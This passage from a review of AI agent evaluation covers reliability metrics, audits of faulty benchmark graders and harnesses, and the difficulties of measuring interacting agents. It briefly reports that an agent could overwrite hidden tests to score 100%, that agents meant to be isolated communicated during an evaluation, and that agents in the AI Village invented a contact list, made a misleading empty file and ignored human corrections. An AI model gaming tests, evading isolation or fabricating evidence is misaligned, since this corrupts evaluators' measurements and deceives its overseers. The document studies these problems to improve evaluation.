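| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |
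| 95% chance on half the tasks, 45% on the other half | 70% | 95% | 43% |
| Always solves 70% of tasks, never solves the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on *FinancialAuditBench* | 69% | 84% | 50% |

When tasks differ in difficulty, pass@4 (the share solved at least once in four runs) and pass^4 (the share solved in all four) are closer together than they would be if every task were equally hard, because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks and failing on the hard ones. The average success rate doesn't show how close they are. On *FinancialAuditBench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both solve 29% of tasks on a single run, but GLM-5.2 solves 16% of tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3 solves almost none in all eight.

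In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs, and solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

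The measure that matters depends on whether someone can recognize a success. If a reliable test can pick out the one good patch among several, pass@k describes what the user gets. In the flight-delay experiment, each retry procedure made three attempts, rejected any that broke the task's rules, and kept the best of the rest, as judged on data the agent could see. This improved the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to a larger model (0.0091). An agent that issues refunds unattended gets no second try, so its owner should care more about pass^k. Both formulas also require that runs do not influence one another.

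### Measures of agent reliability

Unstable results often come from a limited set of tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times, and the agent's overall score barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 changed between runs. An average can stay steady despite many such changes when gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

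*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes summarizing stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from lasting differences between tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a value of 0.78 for a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks, so 22% of the variance came from chance. The model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. Estimates of stability also vary. Scores changed between runs on 25% of the 87 tasks, but on 46% of a subset of 50 in a repeat of the exercise.

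*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether identical runs turn out alike | Outcomes, actions and costs over five runs |
| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failures | Success after rewording the instructions |
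| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Success on 80% of tasks where it states 80% confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | Charging a customer the wrong amount |

Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

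The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on part of tau-bench. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, even as success rates rose. Calibration, the match between confidence and results, improved noticeably, as did safety. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with simulated tool failures, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the task.

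A model that goes from always failing some tasks to always passing them raises its pass^k without becoming more consistent, so these findings are compatible with the high pass^k scores of the strongest models. The evidence is fairly narrow because it covers only two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness might have made the same models more or less consistent.

### What repetition cannot repair

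Averaging over many runs removes only errors that differ between runs. If a grader rejects a correct answer every time, more runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) shows how large such errors can be by comparing pass rates before and after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired faulty tasks. The average pass rate across all the agents tested rose from 5% to 80% on polyglot-c-py, a programming task. On overfull-hbox, it fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken setup had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, so it had accepted wrong ones. A rise of 75 points is too large to be chance, but chance could explain some of the smaller changes, such as a fall from 75% to 68% on a third task.

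A benchmark error that affects every run can even make an agent look reliable. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Success rates were significantly higher than on the full set, and the agents' confidence matched their results better, but consistency did not reliably improve. That makes sense, because an agent graded against a wrong answer key can fail in the same way on all five runs, and five identical failures count as perfect consistency.

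## Audits of what graders reward and who did the work

Auditors look directly for errors that repeated runs can't remove. They check whether a capable agent could solve the tasks as written, whether the harness leaves the relevant work to the model, and whether the grader accepts good work and rejects bad work.

Some of these checks take almost no compute. An auditor can compare the scores the grader gives to an empty submission, an invented one and a correct one, without using a model.

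### A benchmark that a script could pass

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports an audit of ComtradeBench, which some of the auditors had built. In this benchmark, an agent downloads trade records from a simulated online service that returns them one page at a time. The service sometimes rejects a request, repeats records or mixes in summary rows. The agent should retry failed requests, fetch every page, remove the duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean records with a report on what it did.

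On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no model scored 96.8. The script did so well because ordinary code in the standard harness already made the decisions that mattered. That code retried failed requests, worked through the pages, removed unwanted rows and submitted the result. The model only filled in a template, with choices such as which query to run.

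The grader also never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It scored correctness by checking the number of records against the number in the agent's own report, and it awarded points for robustness if the log contained any mention of a retry. The researchers tested it with three submissions that had equally tidy reports. An empty submission scored 0.648 out of 1. A set of 2,345 invented records scored 0.987, the same as the 2,345 correct records. In a further test, the score for correct records fell by 0.398 when the report contradicted them.

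### Why the scores reveal nothing about the model

The paper argues that no analysis of such a leaderboard could recover a property of the models:

1. A score depends on the model, the harness and the grader.
2. If the harness makes every decision that affects the result, two models that fill in the template alike produce the same submission.
3. The grader looks only at the form of the submission and the report that comes with it, so both models get the same score.
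4. This holds for every such pair of models. The score therefore stays constant when the model changes, and nobody can infer anything about a model from a constant.

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data of the same kind could not determine it. A leaderboard with one harness per model has a related problem because it mixes the model effect with other effects, whereas in this case the data contain no model effect at all.

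Step 3 makes a stronger assumption than the argument needs. Any consistent grader gives identical submissions the same score, so the harness alone can produce the tie. The grader's fault matters only when submissions differ.

The paper also argues the converse, that if the model makes all the important decisions and the score always rises with the true quality of the work, then a difference between two models facing the same data and faults reflects a difference in their behavior. Auditors should therefore list the decisions that the benchmark claims to test and check that the harness leaves all of them to the model. If it doesn't, the developers can either give those decisions back to the model or describe the score as a result for the whole system.

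The model must also have a real choice. In an intermediate version of ComtradeBench, the model decided only whether to retry or skip a page after a fault. The models never skipped in 120 runs, so this decision could not distinguish between them.

### Repairing the harness and the grader

To test the argument, the researchers crossed two harnesses with two graders. The new harness left every decision to the model. The new grader compared the records with the true ones using the F1 score,

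F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. An agent that submits two-thirds of the true records and no wrong ones scores 0.8. Seven models attempted one task, with five different sets of random faults.

| | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | All seven models score 0.987 | All seven models score 1.000 |
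| New harness | Scores from 0.000 to 0.948 | Scores from 0.000 to 1.000 |

Replacing only the grader did not change the ranking. The original harness submitted the same correct records whichever model it contained, so the better grader rightly gave all seven models full marks. The original grader would also have accepted invented records, but this fault could go unnoticed because the harness submitted correct ones.

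Replacing only the harness did separate the models, but the original grader then scored them wrongly. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.948 and GPT-5 0.768, although both had submitted exactly the right records, and it gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523, although it had submitted no correct records. With the harness and the grader both repaired, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored zero.

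A larger test with both repairs covered eight models on five tasks, with ten runs per task. Average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar averages (0.930 and 0.924), but GPT-5's worst run scored zero and Haiku's scored 0.787.

The original grader had produced a false finding in the researchers' own work. They had predicted in advance that steadily worsening faults would harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Under the original grader, GPT-5's results supported the prediction by a small but statistically significant margin. When the researchers regraded the runs against the true records, the effect disappeared.

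These experiments show convincingly that ComtradeBench had both faults and that one could hide the other. They are weaker evidence about other benchmarks because ComtradeBench is a stylized test, the audit was retrospective, and some of the auditors also built the benchmark. The two-by-two comparison used a single task with 25 records.

The repaired version also measures some things its users may not care about. It requires the model to write out every clean record again in its submission, whereas a sensible product would let ordinary code write the file. Llama could fetch about 83% of the records when the harness handled the file, but it submitted nothing when it had to handle the file itself. The researchers excluded one task because writing out its 750 records would have taken about 40,000 tokens, and they allowed only 6,000 or 12,000.

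GPT-4o's low score has a similar complication. The model began every run by asking for page 0, although the pages start at 1. The service rejected the request but attached the same "retry" flag that it used for temporary faults. In 14 of the 30 runs, GPT-4o then tried another page and succeeded. In the other 16, it kept repeating the bad request and failed. A more careful model would have noticed the mistake, but the flag wrongly indicated that the same request might work later.

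### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer a general method, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew it from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist has three parts:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. An impossible task violates this, and so does a shortcut.
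- Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.
- Reporting covers whether the developers publish their data and code, disclose known flaws and give measures of uncertainty.

ComtradeBench lacks task validity, because its harness let a script pass, and outcome validity, because its grader accepted invented records. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and shortcomings in reporting in all ten. The table shows some of the flaws, including one in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhu and colleagues separately helped to repair.

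| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| tau-bench (airline tasks) | Some requests are impossible, and doing nothing counts as correctly refusing them | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
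| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looks for a SLEEP command in a log, without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

The 28 points for OSWorld are marks that a real agent deserved but did not receive. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, and it does not show that any agent on the leaderboard did so. Both flaws are worth fixing, but only the OSWorld figure measures the error in a published score.

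A smaller survey in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* suggests that ComtradeBench's grader is unusual. The survey classifies the graders of nine benchmarks, four by running them on test submissions and five by reading their code. Six mainly check the outcome of the work, and one checks whether a command meets a specification. ToolBench's grader relies on a language model's opinion, with no correct answer to compare against. ComtradeBench's is the only one that grades just form and self-reports.

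### What audits found in tau-bench

The same researchers tested the grader of tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, by altering a successful run. When they corrupted a change to the database or replaced a required answer with a wrong one, the score fell from 1 to 0, so they concluded that the grader responds to outcomes. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless list tau-bench among the benchmarks with invalid grading. Both conclusions have a basis. The grader detects a wrong change because it compares the final database with the correct one. But it can't distinguish an agent that understood why it should refuse a request from one that never did anything, and an audit can rule out only the faults it tests for.

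The harness was a larger concern. The researchers ran three models on 15 retail tasks in each of Tau-bench's four harnesses. GPT-4o solved ten tasks in the tool-calling harness and six in ReAct, a difference of 0.267 in average score. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness.

GPT-4o's four-task difference was not statistically significant, and one combination's score rose from 11 tasks to 13 when the researchers reran it unchanged. ReAct was the worst harness for all three models, which is more telling. The cause is unclear. A badly formed tool call ends a run in the tool-calling harness but not in ReAct, which should have helped ReAct.

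Another of the four harnesses shows the model example conversations before it starts. The HAL team found from its logs that the airline examples overlapped with the benchmark's test tasks, so the model could see test material in advance. The team withdrew its results for that harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* audited retail tasks, and its 0.267 gap doesn't involve this harness, but the paper advises caution about its own results with it.

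HAL's remaining tau-bench results had a different problem. Across nine models on 41 airline tasks, its general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower than the tool-calling harness. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to how runs ended. Tau-bench calls its grader only when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer closes the conversation. The general-purpose harness often sent a final message and stopped, so only 51% of its runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for the tool-calling harness. HAL's software recorded ungraded runs as failures.

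Liu graded the ungraded runs with the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents. The general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks where the correct result leaves the database unchanged, which an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%, and in 23 of the previously ungraded runs the agent had made the required change. The general-purpose harness's apparent disadvantage was mostly due to when the grader ran. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning to the leaderboard.

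Liu suggests that every leaderboard report the share of runs that reached the grader. Listing "51% graded" beside the 30% score would have shown readers that nearly half the runs never reached the grader.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Before releasing Terminal-Bench 2.0, its developers had people and language models review the tasks and also tried to cheat the tests. Users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months. *Benchmarks as Software* describes the audit that followed. One AI agent collected the task files, old trajectories and user reports. A second classified any defect and proposed a repair. A third challenged that conclusion and reran the reference solution. The maintainers made the final decision.

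The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one:

- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One grader required a database file to stay identical down to the last byte, which the instructions never mentioned.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In 8 tasks, the environment or its limits on resources could make a correct solution fail.

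The human decision was necessary because the agents missed 8 of the 28 defective tasks on the final list and wrongly flagged 15 sound ones.

The maintainers also had to choose what to change when a task's instructions and tests disagreed. The Chinese developer Z.ai had earlier rewritten the instructions to say what the tests checked. This makes a task fair but can give away part of the solution. The Terminal-Bench maintainers more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, which keeps the task as hard as its author intended.

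Nineteen agents then attempted both versions. Individual scores rose by as much as 12 points, but the ranking changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean identical rankings). The largest gains came where tests had been rejecting valid solutions. On a task about identifying cells in images, for example, no run passed before the repair and 53% passed afterwards. Most of the defective tasks were hard, so repairing them helped strong agents more than weak ones. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the new version.

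The researchers also compared harnesses under different time limits. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. With 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's lead came mainly from working faster, which matters to a waiting customer but is weak evidence of which problems the model can solve.

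### When a flawed benchmark still ranks agents correctly

A defect that affects all agents alike changes their scores but not their order. Suppose 30% of the tasks on a benchmark are impossible. An agent that solves 80% of the other tasks scores 56%, and one that solves 70% of them scores 49%. The first still leads, but by 7 points instead of 10. The order can change only if the defect affects some agents more than others, just as a harness can change the order of models only if it affects some of them more than others.

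Terminal-Bench 2.0 was close to the first case, but a correlation of 0.958 leaves room for more movement than it may suggest. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each one moved. With 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48. That could mean 12 agents moving two places each. In fact, no agent moved more than three places, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was one that climbed three. The two versions also share 61 unchanged tasks, which would keep the rankings similar even if the repaired tasks ranked the agents quite differently.

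*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 image-recognition models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The models' ranking on the images whose labels needed correcting differed markedly from their ranking on the original test set.

Liu stresses that errors reorder leaderboards, which seems to conflict with the stable ranking on Terminal-Bench, but the numbers conflict less than the conclusions do. When the maintainers of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, corrected the grading of its banking tasks, one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth, but only 4 of the 136 pairs of entries (3%) changed order. In HAL's airline results, where the fault depended on how each harness ended a conversation, grading every run reversed 48 of 351 pairs (14%). The HAL error changed the ranking more because it mostly affected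 one harness.

Memorization can also make a defective task harder for some models than for others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that had never seen those notes could write a good patch and still fail the tests.

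A similar problem may affect SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Yet frontier models reach 80.3% on it. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass, but there are too few of these to explain the score. The best models must also be passing some tasks that have overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions, either by guessing well or by remembering.

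A benchmark's ranking may be reliable even when its scores are not. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet results are stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), replacing the language model that graded agents with another raised scores by about 11.5 points but left the order unchanged. A company choosing between the agents could have used either grader, but one that required a score of 70% before deployment could have reached opposite decisions depending on the grader. The same applies to safety thresholds.

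An audit that examines only failures can introduce its own bias. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit was not designed to catch tests that accept wrong patches. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, started from the failures of a single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent, and acknowledges that other agents may fail on other tasks and reveal other errors. Repairs based on one agent's failures remove errors that hurt that agent but may leave errors that hurt its competitors. Auditors can reduce this bias by examining several agents' failures along with a sample of their successes.

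## Why measurement gets harder when agents interact

The experiments and audits so far mostly tested one agent at a time, on tasks that stayed the same whatever the agent did. When agents interact, part of each agent's task is another agent, which has its own model and harness and whose behavior also varies by chance. Everything that can distort a single agent's score still applies, and interaction adds several more problems. The small examples below are invented to show how each one works.

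### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose an evaluator has four models and three harnesses. Combining each model with each harness gives 4 × 3 = 12 agents. If the agents work in pairs, and a pair can include two copies of the same agent, there are 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 possible pairs. If they work in teams of four, again allowing copies, there are (15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / 24 = 1,365 possible teams. Running every team of four once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take 682,500 runs, compared with 6,000 for the twelve agents on their own.

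These counts don't include roles. In a team with a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer, it matters which agent does which job, and the number of possible teams rises to 12⁴ = 20,736. Each team also has several versions, depending on which members can message each other.

The evaluator could skip most of this work if the agents' contributions added up, as in the additive score model for models and harnesses. Twelve numbers, one per agent, would then predict the scores of all 1,365 teams. If agents also affected one another in pairs, but never in threes or fours, 78 numbers would be enough. But to find out whether either shortcut is accurate, the evaluator has to test some of the larger teams.

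*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, concludes that single-agent scores alone cannot reveal some failures. Suppose one office agent can read customer records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record when tested by itself, but together they can if the first passes a record to the second.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, adds that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so each combination needs repeated runs. Evaluators usually cope by simplifying the simulation, which makes it less like the real deployment. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varying the team's members or organization where possible,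 to see whether the results hold up, and keeping both fixed when reproducing a result. Varying the team this way covers only a sample of the combinations, but it is much better than testing one team and assuming that the rest behave similarly.

### Rankings that go in a circle

When agents compete, an agent's score also depends on its opponents. In this illustration, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The last column shows the results after adding an identical copy of C, which wins half its games against the original.

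| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% | 43.3% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 56.7% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 50% |

At first, all three agents tie. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to (30 + 70 + 70) / 3 = 56.7% and puts B first, although no agent has become better or worse. With ten copies of C, B would average 66% and A 34%.

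Elo ratings, which chess uses, have the same weakness. Elo gives each player a rating r and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

The three original agents would get equal ratings, so Elo would predict an even match every time, when in fact each match has a clear favorite. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that Elo can reproduce a set of win rates only if, for every three players,

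ln(p_AB / p_BA) + ln(p_BC / p_CB) + ln(p_CA / p_AC) = 0,

where p_AB is the chance that A beats B. In the example each term is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the sum is 2.54.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network in 70% of games. The policy version almost always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings gave the wrong favorite in two of these three matchups.

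Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can be common among strong players. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents to play the two-player card game Exploding Kittens and had 50 of them play 500 games against each of the others. Among the top 20, 15% of all trios formed a circle. Some of these circles must be luck, since many matches were close and coin flips would put a quarter of trios in a circle. But in 26 of the 190 pairs of these agents, the lower-rated agent won by a statistically clear margin, and chance would explain only about five of those wins.

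Which agent ranked best also depended on the scoring method. One agent won the largest share of its games, 58.5%, but ranked eighth by the number of opponents it beat, because it won heavily against weak opponents and lost to 11 others. Another won 57.0% of its games and lost to only two opponents. Changing the opponents affected the rankings even more. The three agents with the best records against two language models finished 16th, 17th and 20th in a playoff among 20 of the agents.

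These were small networks trained for one game, so the 15% figure may not carry over to language models in harnesses. But *Who is a Better Player* (2025) also reports circular results among language models playing board games. Experiments that change an agent's partners provide more direct evidence about language-model agents.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating method that adding copies of an agent can't distort. It finds a mix of agents, with a set probability of choosing each one, that no other mix beats on average. If there are several such mixes, it uses the most even one. It then rates every agent by its average result against that mix. In the illustration, the mix is one third each of A, B and C. Adding a copy of C splits C's third into two sixths, and all the agents still tie.

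The method has drawbacks, some of which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. The mix depends on which agents are in the pool, and it can change abruptly. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the match results raises an agent's share of the mix from half to the whole. Nash averaging can also rate agents on a set of tasks by treating the tasks as opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that only a few tasks may then count, even when there is plenty of data. It adds that if a method ignores copies of tasks, evaluators cannot give important tasks more weight.

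Much of this disagreement depends on what the pool represents. If someone entered C twice by accident, or to help B, the second copy adds no information and the rating should ignore it. But if C is a popular product that an agent will meet twice as often as A, 56.7% is the correct forecast for B. An evaluator who knows which opponents an agent will face can weight the results accordingly, while Nash averaging is more useful when the likely opponents are unknown.

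*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes another approach, based on voting. It converts the scores on each task into a ballot that ranks the agents, then combines the ballots with a voting rule. Some voting rules are also unaffected by copies of agents, but ballots don't record how far one agent outscored another, as Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings*.

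Nash averaging is also limited to contests between two sides in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which excludes teams and most negotiations. Other interactions can have many equilibria (stable combinations of choices), with no obvious way to pick one. Marris and colleagues avoid this problem by considering joint plans from which no player would gain by switching to any single fixed choice, and selecting the most stable one. They then rate each choice by the expected change in payoff from switching to it. These ratings are never above zero, and adding copies of a choice does not change them, however many players there are.

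This method tied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for first place on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks for language models. Each model was strong on a different task, so a tie describes them fairly, but it doesn't help a customer who has to choose one.

### Dividing credit within a team

When agents cooperate, evaluators often want to know how much each one contributed. Suppose a planner scores 20 alone, a coder scores 30 alone, and the two score 70 together. Their separate scores add up to 50, so the other 20 points come from working together and can't be credited to either agent alone.

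The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the total by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. It averages what each agent adds over every possible order of joining. With n agents, agent i receives

φ_i = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum covers every group C that leaves out agent i, |C| is the size of the group and v is a group's score. For two agents, as *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains, this is the average of what an agent scores alone and what it adds to the other.

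| | Joins first | Joins second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 20 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 |
| Coder | 30 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 40 |

The values add up to 70, and each agent gets half of the 20 extra points. The split is equal because the Shapley value gives the same share to agents with the same role in a joint gain, not because these two agents were found to contribute equally. With only two agents, the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between their solo scores, here 10 points, however well or badly they work together.

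The Shapley value also doesn't predict what would happen if the team changed. Removing the planner would lower the score by 40 points, not 30, and the effect of a better planner is unknown until someone tries one. The solo scores need some interpretation too, because a coder built to follow a plan may need new instructions before it can work alone, which makes it a slightly different agent.

Larger teams require much more computation, since ten agents form 1,023 possible groups. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) treats computing exact credit as intractable and approximates a worker agent's credit by the drop in reward when that agent is absent. In the illustration, the same rule would give the planner 40 and the coder 50, a total of 90 points for a team that scored 70. The rule can also give too little credit. If two agents each score 60 alone and 60 together, removing either one doesn't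 lower the score, so both get zero. The Shapley value would give them 30 each.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) raises two objections to methods that rerun the team without some of its members. First, these methods ignore the order in which agents work, which can affect whether the same group does well or badly. Second, removing an agent changes every later message, so the rerun may differ from the original for reasons that have little to do with that agent's contribution.

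Their alternative uses a single run. A language model traces which agents supplied the information behind each part of the answer that earned credit, and a version of the Shapley value divides the credit accordingly. For a team of three agents answering medical questions, this method used 86% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents, and it ranked the agents' contributions similarly (Kendall correlation 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings). The tracing is the weak point because the model has to judge what depended on what, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is a single correct answer.

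They also found agents that contributed little but did a lot of damage when they failed. For instance, an agent that only converts files from one format to another adds no information, but the team may fail without it. Dividing credit for a success is therefore a different task from failure attribution.

### Runs that influence one another

The error bars for single agents are calculated as if each run's outcome were independent of the others. If agents exchange hints, one idea can make a whole group succeed or fail, so the evaluator has less evidence than the same number of independent runs would provide.

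Suppose a group contains m runs, each with variance V, and the results of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average combines m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρV, and dividing by m² gives

V/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

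Suppose 1,200 runs fall into 12 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.05 between runs in the same group and none between groups. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,200 runs are worth about 202 independent ones. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points instead of 1.4. To reduce it much further, the evaluator needs more groups rather than larger ones, because with 12 groups and this correlation, even an unlimited number of runs would be worth no more than 12 / 0.05 = 240 independent ones.

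If all 1,200 runs belonged to one group, they would provide only about as much information as 20 independent runs. The evaluator could not tell this from the results, because estimating the correlation requires at least two separate groups. Evaluators therefore need to check that agents are isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated in a July 2026 evaluation at OpenAI.

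Agents can also make the same mistakes without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite research on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Shared mistakes make voting less reliable. If three agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they always err together.

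### Unclear boundaries and agents that adapt

An evaluator has to decide what belongs to a system in order to test it. Reid and colleagues treat this as an open problem because agents and the links between them can change after deployment. A company might test its customer-service agent with people and conclude that it controls every agent involved. Once a customer sends their own agent, the system includes one the company didn't build and can't inspect.

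Agents can also affect one another through shared files. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI Digest, a nonprofit project, lets agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file whose name suggested it contained the contacts. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. An evaluator who recorded messages but not files would have missed much of the explanation for the search.

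When several organizations own the agents, no single organization can test the whole system. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared test environment. Without one, a company can simulate the other organizations' agents, perhaps with copies of its own, but the results depend on how closely the simulated agents match the real ones.

Agents that remember earlier encounters create a different difficulty, because their behavior can change during the test. Suppose agent A negotiates repeatedly with agent B, whose harness keeps notes. A gets the better deal in 70 of the first 100 negotiations, 60 of the next 100, and 50 of the 100 after that. A's average over all 300 is 60%, with a standard error of about 3 points. More negotiations would shrink the standard error, but the average would still be a poor forecast of the next 100.

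The evaluator could erase B's notes before every negotiation. A would stay at about 70%, but the test would leave out B's adaptation, which A's owner will face in practice. If the notes remain, the 300 negotiations form a single sequence in which each result depends on earlier ones. To learn how quickly B usually catches up, the evaluator has to run several sequences from scratch and compare them.

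A benchmark can become out of date as agents across a market adapt. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes a test alongside a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens for the same reservations, and the others may have changed their strategies. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the simulated environment regularly and comparing the agent's current and earlier behavior to see whether the agent itself has changed.

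### Which problems are new

Reid and colleagues say that many, but not all, multi-agent failures are failures a single agent can also have, spread or amplified. For example, if three agents work in sequence, each does its part correctly 90% of the time, and none repairs another's mistakes, the team succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³). A single agent performing three such steps would do no better.

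We can apply the same distinction to measurement by asking whether an evaluator with an unlimited budget could solve the problem with single-agent methods. Such an evaluator could test every combination, which is a larger version of crossing models with harnesses. They could also correct for correlated runs if they knew which runs had influenced one another, much as Miller's correction does for related test questions. Single-agent evaluation also has the problem of dividing credit. Any split of the points that a model and a harness produce only in combination is a convention, and so is any split of the planner and coder's extra 20 points.

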